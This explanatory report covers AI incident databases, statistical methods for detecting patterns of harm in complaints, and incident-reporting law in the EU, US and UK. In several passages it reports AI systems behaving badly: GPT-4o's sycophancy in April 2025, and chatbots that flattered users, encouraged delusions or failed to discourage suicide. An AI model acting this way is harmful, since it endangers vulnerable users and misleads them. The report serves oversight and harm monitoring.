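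Editors' choices also affect what the databases contain. More than a dozen entries in Atherton's list concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. This suggests that similar searches elsewhere would find many more missing cases. Atherton warns against concluding that Kosovo had an unusual amount of AI-related harm.

Workplace harms are hard to find even when they are in the databases. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025), Ledford searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor in August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford used keywords and then picked out 57 relevant incidents from 721 by hand. The OECD monitor had a category for workers, but its entries were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where actors' strikes get far more coverage than a clock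 error that marks a delivery worker late.

A rising number of entries is therefore hard to interpret. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton said the growth partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. But that share could fall without the systems becoming any safer, for example if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

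### Separating reporting from harm

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up three things, which can be written as a simple product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or miles driven. Suppose a system's exposure triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harms that reaches the database doubles. Recorded incidents then triple (3 × ½ × 2), while actual harm rises by only half.

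To separate these factors, the researchers start with a precise "monitoring question", which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The travel company might ask: among customers who book through the assistant and decline insurance, how many pay for it each month? An analyst then estimates both the harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

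1. direct measurement by an authoritative source
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company figures
3. a range suggested by experts
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

The analyst divides estimated harm by estimated exposure and places the result in one of four categories, or calls it unclassifiable if the trends are too uncertain. The weaker of the two estimates limits confidence in the result. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum for harm, since at least the recorded cases happened.

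| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a database captures 1% of harms in both years, twice as many entries means twice as much harm. But if closer media scrutiny raises the share to 2%, the entries will double with no change in harm. The method therefore works best when the analyst can estimate harm from something other than news.

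### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers tested the method on conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared how many of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 had the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and estimated how many instances of the harm each matching entry described. For 2024, it found two full matches, both individual suicides, for a harm count of two. For 2025, it found 12 full matches, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

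Two of the 12 entries accounted for nearly all of this increase. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Six of the other entries concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and one was a general warning from psychologists. The OpenAI entry also seems to belong on the exposure side of the calculation, because a user with suicidal thoughts is at risk of getting a bad answer but hasn't necessarily received one.

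The OECD monitor had eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

For a better estimate, they combined OpenAI's figures with data on how many people use chatbots. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published results that let the researchers estimate how often its models gave undesired answers: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Assuming that other companies' chatbots were similar, they arrived at these totals:

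| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful answers per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

Harm rose by about two thirds while exposure tripled, so the researchers classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. They also ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. The simulation gave 58.6% weight to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The evidence leaves considerable doubt, but chatbots probably became safer per conversation, even though more people received harmful answers than the year before.

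The direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals in millions. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so applying those failure rates to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm. The estimates also assume that all chatbots resemble ChatGPT, which matters more for 2025 because ChatGPT had a smaller share of users that year. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever a user says, could have become more dangerous without changing the overall result. A systemic flaw in one product could be hidden in the same way.

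The incident databases had almost no effect on the classification. If the estimate for 2024 is roughly right, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than one in a million of the harmful conversations. Its entries were still useful for deciding what question to ask, because they describe what happened to particular people.

The researchers got a firmer answer for driverless vehicles, because American companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. The agency recorded 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the miles driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gave a weight of 91% to mitigating. The researchers pieced together their mileage estimates from an industry association's reports and Waymo's announcements.

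### Has an entry ever led to a repair?

McGregor says the AI Incident Database helped shape the OECD's reporting framework and supplied evidence for news stories about deepfake fraud. Researchers and teachers also use it. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which students on a machine learning course came to understand AI's harms better. McGregor calls the database's accomplishments real but "far from enough", and lists no system that a developer repaired because of an entry.

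Richards and colleagues looked at what developers and operators did after 962 incidents. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. These included Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from Gemini. The companies promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently. Detroit police did announce changes to how they used facial recognition, but these followed three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, so it would be hard to credit the database with them.

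Companies may learn from entries without announcing it. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes software that helps a company find past incidents relevant to a planned use of AI. The software comes from Trustible, one of the database's sponsors, and compares what each system is for, because two products can share a risk even if they run on different models. A company planning to use an AI programming assistant might find an incident in which another assistant copied code without a licence. This could prevent a repeated failure, but the article doesn't report a case in which it did. The article also warns that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk.

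McGregor had hoped that companies would share their own incidents, which would supply the technical details missing from news reports. Few have done so, and McGregor blames the fear of lawsuits. A claimant's lawyer could use a candid internal account of how a product hurt someone as evidence against the company. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might get more flaws repaired, but like a confidential settlement, it would leave customers and other developers unaware of them.

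Companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. These could go into a reporting database, which collects many reports about one system. The travel company's 40 complaints would appear there as separate reports, and an analyst could compare their number with the number of bookings. The AI Incident Database would have at most one entry for the fee, and only if a journalist had written about it.

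## How many reports does it take to establish a pattern?

The number depends on how many complaints would arrive without the flaw. Suppose the travel company normally gets about 20 billing complaints a week, and the insurance fee adds 10 more, consistent with its 40 a month. If complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation (a measure of how far a weekly count usually strays from the average) is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. A common threshold for raising an alarm is three standard deviations above the average, which here means 34 complaints. A week with 30 complaints falls short of that, and about one week a year would have 30 or more by chance even without the flaw.

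Over four weeks, the company would expect 80 complaints with a standard deviation of about 9, so the alarm would go off at 107. The flaw brings the total to about 120. Waiting exposes the flaw because the extra complaints grow faster than the random variation.

Counting complaints in a narrower category can reveal a pattern sooner. Suppose customers who declined insurance normally average one billing complaint a week as a group, and all 10 extra complaints come from them. Their count then rises to 11 in the first week. If the true average were still one, the chance of getting 11 or more would be about one in 100 million.

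Checking more categories also produces more false alarms. A category that averages 20 complaints would set off the three-deviation alarm by chance about once in seven years, but a company with 200 such categories would get a false alarm roughly every two weeks. After thousands of comparisons, a jump from 20 complaints to 34 isn't convincing, but a jump from one to 11 still is.

Complaints also tend to cluster, because one storm can delay hundreds of travellers on the same day. The company should therefore check how much its weekly counts have varied in the past before relying on the square root.

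### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* describes a way to search many groups while reports are still arriving. For each one, the method tests whether the group's share of all reports is more than β times its share of all users, where the analyst chooses β.

Suppose 20% of the travel company's customers book through its phone app. With β set at 1.5, the analyst tests whether app customers file more than 30% of the reports. By the same measure, ChatGPT's Nerdy setting was over-represented among mentions of goblins by a factor of about 27. Groups can overlap, and they don't have to be demographic. The researchers suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and an AI company could group users by model version.

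An analyst who checks after every report has many chances to mistake a run of bad luck for a pattern. If the analyst runs an ordinary 5% significance test each time and never stops checking, they are certain to eventually raise a false alarm about a group that filed exactly 30% of reports.

The researchers tried several solutions, and the one that worked best overall works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report coming from an app customer, at odds that would be fair if those customers filed 30% of reports. With a moderate stake, each report from an app customer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35, and every other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the share really is 30%, the gambler breaks even on average (0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1), and a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of *ever* reaching $10 is at most one in ten, however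 often anyone checks. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence that app customers file more than 30% of reports. If they actually file half, the money grows by about 7% per report and typically passes $10 after about 34 reports.

To allow for many groups, the researchers divide the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the gambler must turn $1 into $290 before the analyst flags any of them. With 115 groups, the target is $1,150. In the app example, this would take about 82 and 102 reports, so testing four times as many groups requires only about 20 more reports. (The full method also adjusts the stake after every report.)

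### How much of the excess is harm?

A group may file more reports because the system harms it more often or because its members complain more readily. To separate the two, the researchers use the number of reports per harmful event, which they call the report-to-incidence ratio. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then:

relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

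The proof starts with Bayes' rule, which implies that a group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate divided by everyone's reporting rate. A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm, so this ratio equals the group's relative risk of harm multiplied by a second ratio, the group's reports per harm divided by everyone's. If the first ratio is at least β and the second is at most *b*, the relative risk must be at least β ÷ *b*.

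In the researchers' example, a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least 1.75, and no group files more than 25% more reports per harm than average. The group's relative risk of harm is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4.

Suppose the group makes up 10,000 of a company's 100,000 customers (10%) and files 70 of the 400 reports the company receives (17.5%). If customers file an average of one report for every ten people harmed, then 4,000 customers were harmed, or 4%. If the group files at most 1.25 reports for every ten members harmed, its 70 reports imply that at least 560 members were harmed. That is at least 5.6% of the group, or 1.4 times the average rate.

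The 25% limit is an assumption that the reports can't confirm. If the group's members were 75% more likely to report harm, the same 70 reports would be consistent with the group suffering no more harm than anyone else.

A second result allows for mistaken reports from unharmed people. Suppose a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.5. Its unharmed members report as often as the average user, and its harmed members report twice as often. Half the group must then have been harmed, because only an even mix of the two rates averages 1.5. The researchers point out that this rate of harm would be extremely high for any system, whatever happened to other groups.

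### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers first tried their tests on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of possible vaccine side effects, which accepts reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The researchers went through the reports in the order they arrived and compared 29 age and sex groups with official vaccination figures.

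With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, although regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until about then. With β at 3, the test needed 80 reports to flag the men and 302 to flag the boys. Doctors had published individual cases early that year, but studies identifying young men as the group most at risk came later.

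This was easier than watching for an unknown side effect, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. To watch 1,000 symptoms at once with the same protection against false alarms, they would have needed roughly twice as many reports. Young men also get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine, so their share of the reports could not by itself prove that the vaccine caused it.

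For mortgages, the researchers used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large American lenders. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No reports existed, so they simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In the second, everyone who was refused reported. In the third, applicants in the worst financial position were the most likely to report.

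The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group.

| β | Healthy applicants report most | All refused applicants report | Struggling applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

At a β of 1.2, the first group flagged had a true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70 on average, so the test was finding real disparities. When struggling applicants reported most, the test flagged a group sooner, but that group tended to be less severely affected. In one such case, with β at 1.6, a faster, approximate test needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

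Small increases in β greatly raise the number of reports needed. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it as more reports arrive, which their method allows without collecting new data. They knew the true refusal rates, which an outsider with only complaints would not know. Even those rates don't prove discrimination, because a lender may have another reason to refuse someone with little debt, such as a poor credit history.

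### Refunds, campaigns and AI-written complaints

An analyst can get a group's share of users wrong. If the analyst uses a year-old figure of 20% for app users, who now make up 30% of the travel company's customers, a normal rate of reporting will make them seem over-represented by a factor of 1.5. The company can correct the figure from its booking records, but an outside group may have to estimate it.

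Refunds can change who reports a flaw. Suppose a company has equal numbers of app and website customers, and a flaw leads 100 of each to complain. The company refunds 80 of the app customers and 20 of the website customers, and the rest of those who complained go to a consumer group. The consumer group receives 20 reports from app customers and 80 from website customers. Website customers are half of all customers but file 80% of the reports, so they appear over-represented by a factor of 1.6, although the flaw affected both equally.

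Refunds can also hide a real disparity. If 400 app customers and 100 website customers complain, and the company refunds 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the consumer group receives 80 reports from the unrefunded customers in each. The company may not have intended this, and may only have been more generous to the customers with the most trouble. Recording each complaint before deciding on a refund, and sharing refunded complaints too, would avoid both errors.

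AI systems now help decide some remedies, so they could introduce such a bias without anyone intending it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had three AI systems choose remedies for American financial complaints that had been rewritten in styles typical of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, but how often they received money differed by at most half a percentage point, far too little to cause the distortion in the example above. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, which is unfair to individuals but would barely affect a group's share of reports if it happened at random.

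AI also makes complaints easier to write. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman in the UK were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026), which attributes the rise to people knowing their rights, housing reform and AI tools. The researcher Chris Schmitz has collected 84 possible cases of what he calls "agentic flooding" in 11 jurisdictions. Most showed little change until 2022 and then faster and faster growth, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the growth, and some of the new claims come from people with a valid case who would otherwise have failed.

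A general rise in complaining would set off the travel company's weekly alarm even if its service had not changed. If billing complaints rose from 20 to 40 because customers began using chatbots to write them, the count would be more than four standard deviations above the old average. Comparing each group's share of complaints is more reliable, because doubling every group's reports leaves the shares the same. But if app customers were the first to use chatbots for complaints, their share would rise even if they were harmed no more than before.

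The extra complaints also take time to read. A British MP's caseworker estimated that half the emails the office receives involve AI, and said these are much more complicated to deal with (Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*).

Deliberate campaigns are a more serious problem, because the statistical guarantee concerns only who files reports, not whether the reports are true. Suppose app customers are 20% of users and have filed 60 of 300 reports, also 20%. Adding 43 false reports in their name would raise their share of reports to 30%. A campaign could also hide a disparity. If app customers had filed 120 of the 300 reports, or 40%, adding 300 false reports from other customers would lower their share to 20%.

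The travel company could require a booking number with each report, count customers instead of messages, and check a random sample of reports against its records. It shouldn't discard complaints just because they use similar wording, since a hundred customers with the same problem may have asked the same chatbot to help write their complaints.

### A proposal for aggregated individual reporting

In June 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed that AI systems have a permanent version of this process, called aggregated individual reporting. They revised the proposal a year later. It has three parts: people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain results lead to action. A company that fixed each reported bug separately would have only the first part.

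VAERS staff look for unusually frequent side effects across all reports. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing those complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. This suggests that a database built to get each person an answer may not be used to find patterns, even if it contains them.

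When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, Twitter served as an informal substitute for a reporting system. Likes and reposts showed that many people had met the same problem, and users could easily illustrate it with a funny or shocking screenshot. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with severe delusions that seemed connected to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but did not lead to a comparable public response. Dai and colleagues suspect that Reddit's long personal stories were less persuasive as evidence of a pattern. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that OpenAI could withdraw an update more easily than it could prevent delusions that develop over weeks.

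Collecting reports more deliberately has worked elsewhere. FairFare gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who have used the figures to organise and influence legislation. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worse for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed its system because of the study.

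Choosing an administrator involves a compromise. A developer such as OpenAI knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore or conceal bad results. An independent charity can publish what it finds but may not know how many people use the system. An organisation that buys the system falls between the two. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about software that writes up appointments, learn that it often gets the timing of medicines wrong, then warn staff and press the supplier for a fix.

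Dai and colleagues accept two main objections. First, reports are poor data, because too few people may take part, some groups report more than others, and organised users may try to manipulate the result. They reply that statistical methods can correct for some of these problems, and that only a working system will show how serious they are. Second, nobody may act on the findings. A developer might have no incentive to, and an outside project might run out of money, as some earlier ones seem to have done. Their only solution is to choose the administrator carefully. These replies support trying the idea but don't show that it will work, and Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

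Dai and colleagues suggest that publishing interim results could encourage more people to report, but this could also make the statistical test less reliable. Someone who reads that app customers keep paying for insurance they declined is more likely to check their own receipt and report the same problem. This would help find more victims, but the basic test assumes that reports are independent, and these would not be. An analyst could run the test on reports filed before publication and use the later ones to find people who are owed money.

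In a short follow-up on mechanism design (the study of how rules and rewards affect behaviour), Dai and colleagues discuss two unsolved problems: how to reward useful reports, and how to draw reliable conclusions when reports are not an independent random sample. They describe the work as in progress.

Paying for reports is difficult when nobody can check whether they are true. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) proposes rewarding people whose yes-or-no answer matches the group's overall answer and penalising those whose answer doesn't. This makes sense for peer reviewers who have all read the same paper. It would work badly for complaints, because if one customer in 100 was charged the wrong fee, that customer would be penalised for honestly disagreeing with the other 99. A bonus for reports that an investigation later confirms would be safer,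 though it would reward only people whose cases somebody investigates.

### Flaws that affect everyone equally

If a flaw harms every group at the same rate, and the groups are equally likely to report it, each group's share of the reports will match its share of users. Comparing these shares will not reveal the flaw, however many people it affects. The analyst needs to compare the overall rate of reports with a baseline instead. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* notes that existing systems for vaccines commonly do this. The travel company's weekly count is a test of this kind.

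As with overrides, the company should divide the number of complaints by the number of bookings. The insurance fee raises complaints from 360 to 400 per 100,000 bookings. At 100,000 bookings a month, a test on all complaints would typically take about two months to pass the three-deviation alarm threshold. A test on billing complaints alone would typically take about two weeks, so choosing a relevant category still helps when no group of customers stands out.

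A flaw present since launch causes no rise to detect, as with the steady override rates at the Mayo Clinic. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that judging incidents one at a time misses harm that builds up across a population. They recommend monitoring such harm against a set tolerance, an approach borrowed from financial services. The travel company might decide, for instance, that no more than one customer in 10,000 should pay for insurance they declined. Its rate of 1,000 in 100,000 is 100 times that limit, even if the rate has never changed.

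As with insurance denials that nobody appealed, measuring the rate of wrong charges requires a random sample. If one booking in 100 were affected, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong charge.

An auditor can often find a flaw with fewer checks by using earlier results to choose each case. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this approach on simulated AI systems with varying degrees of damage, using statistics that stay valid however often the auditor looks. The tests did not report failures where none existed. But the paper warns that people may misread a pass as proof that a system is robust, when it shows only that the system passed those audits. It also suggests that prior knowledge could reduce the number of cases needed. Complaints can supply that knowledge. If 20,000 of the travel company's 100,000 customers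 declined insurance, all 1,000 wrong charges are among them. An auditor who had read the tickets would then need to check only about 60 of those customers' bookings to have the same 95% chance of finding a wrong charge.

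## Does the law require anyone to look for patterns?

With the right records, the travel company could find the insurance fee, but the main AI laws don't require it to look. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York had made AI incident reporting compulsory. These laws cover certain kinds of system or very serious events, so a booking assistant that overcharges people falls outside the reporting duties in all three.

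The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or welfare decisions, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Must anyone combine it? |
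|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Nobody, but providers must monitor their own high-risk systems | Selling the system | The provider, whose monitoring plan authorities can inspect | Yes, the provider must analyse its data |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | No |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone who chooses to complain | Grounds to think someone has broken the Act | A national authority or the AI Office | No |
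| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Partly, under a voluntary code |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, the office must summarise reports yearly from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office issues a yearly report |

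### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 72, 73 and 85 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But in July the EU adopted an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed the rules defining high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only one chapter of the Act, and the articles on monitoring and incidents are in another.

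Even so, those articles probably don't bind anyone yet. In a presentation on the draft law, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act "do not yet have practical effect". The final law postpones the same sections as the draft.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore use hiring software released in 2026 for years without anyone having a duty under the Act to analyse its failures. The provider might even prefer small patches to a thorough repair, because the repair could count as a significant change.

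Preparations are also behind schedule. The Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reporting by August 2025 but still had only a draft in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems.

### What the EU will require for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to requiring a search for patterns. Under it, providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A company that sells hiring software could not comply just by answering each rejected applicant who complained.

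But the analysis is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The article doesn't mention complaints or root causes, and it doesn't require the provider to look for people already harmed. Rejected applicants will usually complain to the employer, and the article says only that deployers "may" supply data.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify a method of analysis either. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans but will now publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Some flexibility makes sense, because hiring software and a surgical robot fail in different ways, but it will also make different providers' results harder for an authority to compare.

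Article 73 of the EU AI Act concerns single events, which it calls serious incidents. These are events that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for infrastructure disruption and for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means that a company has broken the law in the same way in several countries. A widespread infringement is a pattern, so someone has to compare cases before anyone can report it.

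The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one aim of these reports, so that authorities can identify "potentially harmful patterns". Mengesha and colleagues object that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. However, the Commission's *Article 73* requires national authorities to tell the Commission immediately about every serious incident, so one body should eventually know about them all. But the article doesn't require the Commission to analyse the incidents together, or providers to say how many people used the system, which the Commission would need to calculate a failure rate.

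After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, the provider must inform the authorities first. This could protect evidence that a silent software update would destroy.

### Complaints to the AI Office

Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain under Article 85. Authorities must take complaints "into account" when they supervise the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. This duty is weaker than the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation that officials send significant tribunal rulings to senior staff.

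The European Commission's AI Office now has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) explains that these include systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group. One office will receive complaints that might otherwise have been split among 27 countries, which should make repeated failures easier to notice.

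The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is only for breaches of the AI Act, so someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer would still have to take a complaint about inaccurate personal data to a data protection regulator. Complainants must also give their names, but a separate tool lets people with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously. An employee who has read hundreds of support tickets may know far more about a flaw than any customer.

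If the AI Office opens a case, the company can offer commitments to comply with the Act, and the office can make them binding and close the case. This resembles a settlement, but the office must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision, so other users can find out what the company promised to change.

### Duties already in effect

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models (models "with systemic risk" in the Act) have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. The Commission published a form for these reports that November, based on Commitment 9 of a voluntary code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Under the code, providers should include a root cause analysis and any related patterns they found while monitoring the model, including combined figures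 on near misses. But they have to report such a pattern only if it is connected to a serious incident, so they would not have to report thousands of bad answers that each did minor harm.

It is too early to judge how well this works. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of one incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but may not require reports of future incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office also gave an advisory forum an overview of recent incidents that month, so it does look at some incidents together, even though Article 73 doesn't require it to.

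Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. To comply, the provider needs adequate safeguards to prevent this output and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives examples of safeguards, including filters, training the model to refuse, and ways for people to report abuse. Deleting each reported image would not be enough if the generator kept producing similar ones.

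California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers only a few companies, and its "critical safety incidents" include cases where losing control of a model causes death or injury. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. A yearly summary of California's reports could show that several companies have had the same kind of near-disaster, but neither law would require a company to report wrongly charged travellers, however many there were.

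### Rules that begin with complaints

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, requires them in its handbook to identify and remedy recurring or systemic problems when they handle complaints. It suggests that they analyse individual complaints for common root causes, consider whether those causes affect other products, and correct them where reasonable. Firms should also consider whether to compensate customers who lost money but never complained. This goes further than the similar duty of American medical device makers to analyse complaints.

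The rule doesn't depend on the technology. If a British insurer's chatbot added the unwanted insurance, the insurer would have to find out why it kept getting the same complaint, whether the cause was a language model or a badly designed form. The duty applies to ordinary complaints, not only to those involving a death. The firm combines the complaints itself and regularly sends the regulator figures on them.

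Payment protection insurance shows how slowly such rules can work. British banks sold it alongside loans, often to people who didn't want it or could never have claimed on it. The charity Citizens Advice made a "super-complaint" about the whole market in 2005. Banks later challenged the regulator's guidance on complaints, including the part about customers who had not complained, and lost in court in 2011. They eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation. The duty to look for root causes did not prevent years of bad sales, but it helped the regulator insist that banks also consider customers who had not complained.

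Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, an organisation that meets set criteria can make a super-complaint to the regulator, Ofcom. It can complain that a feature of online services, or the conduct of the companies behind them, is causing significant harm or risks doing so. Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single company only if it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. The organisation has to collect the evidence of a pattern, so the procedure works best where a charity already hears from many of the people affected. The procedure does not require companies to examine the complaints they receive.

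### State attorneys general

US state attorneys general can act for the public under consumer protection law without a specific AI law. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flattered users or encouraged delusions, citing several reported deaths. They asked the companies to allow independent audits and to notify users who had been exposed to harmful answers, much as companies do after a data breach. This would amount to a look-back, but the letter only requested it and did not create a duty.

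Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

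The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. A state can combine harms that would otherwise appear in separate private lawsuits, and can ask a court to change how the company treats everyone. But a state acts only after many people have been hurt, and each attorney general decides which cases to pursue.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

If reporting is voluntary, companies that report problems run a legal risk that their competitors can avoid by staying silent. A legal duty to report puts them all in the same position, and can also reveal cases that never reached the news. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to know what happens after a model's release.

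Incident reports cost money to write and to read. In its presentation on the draft law, the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its larger role, and that member states would need 117 between them to do the same work. Those figures cover supervision in general, but someone will have to read the reports. If nobody does, companies will have spent time on paperwork that they could have spent fixing the problem.

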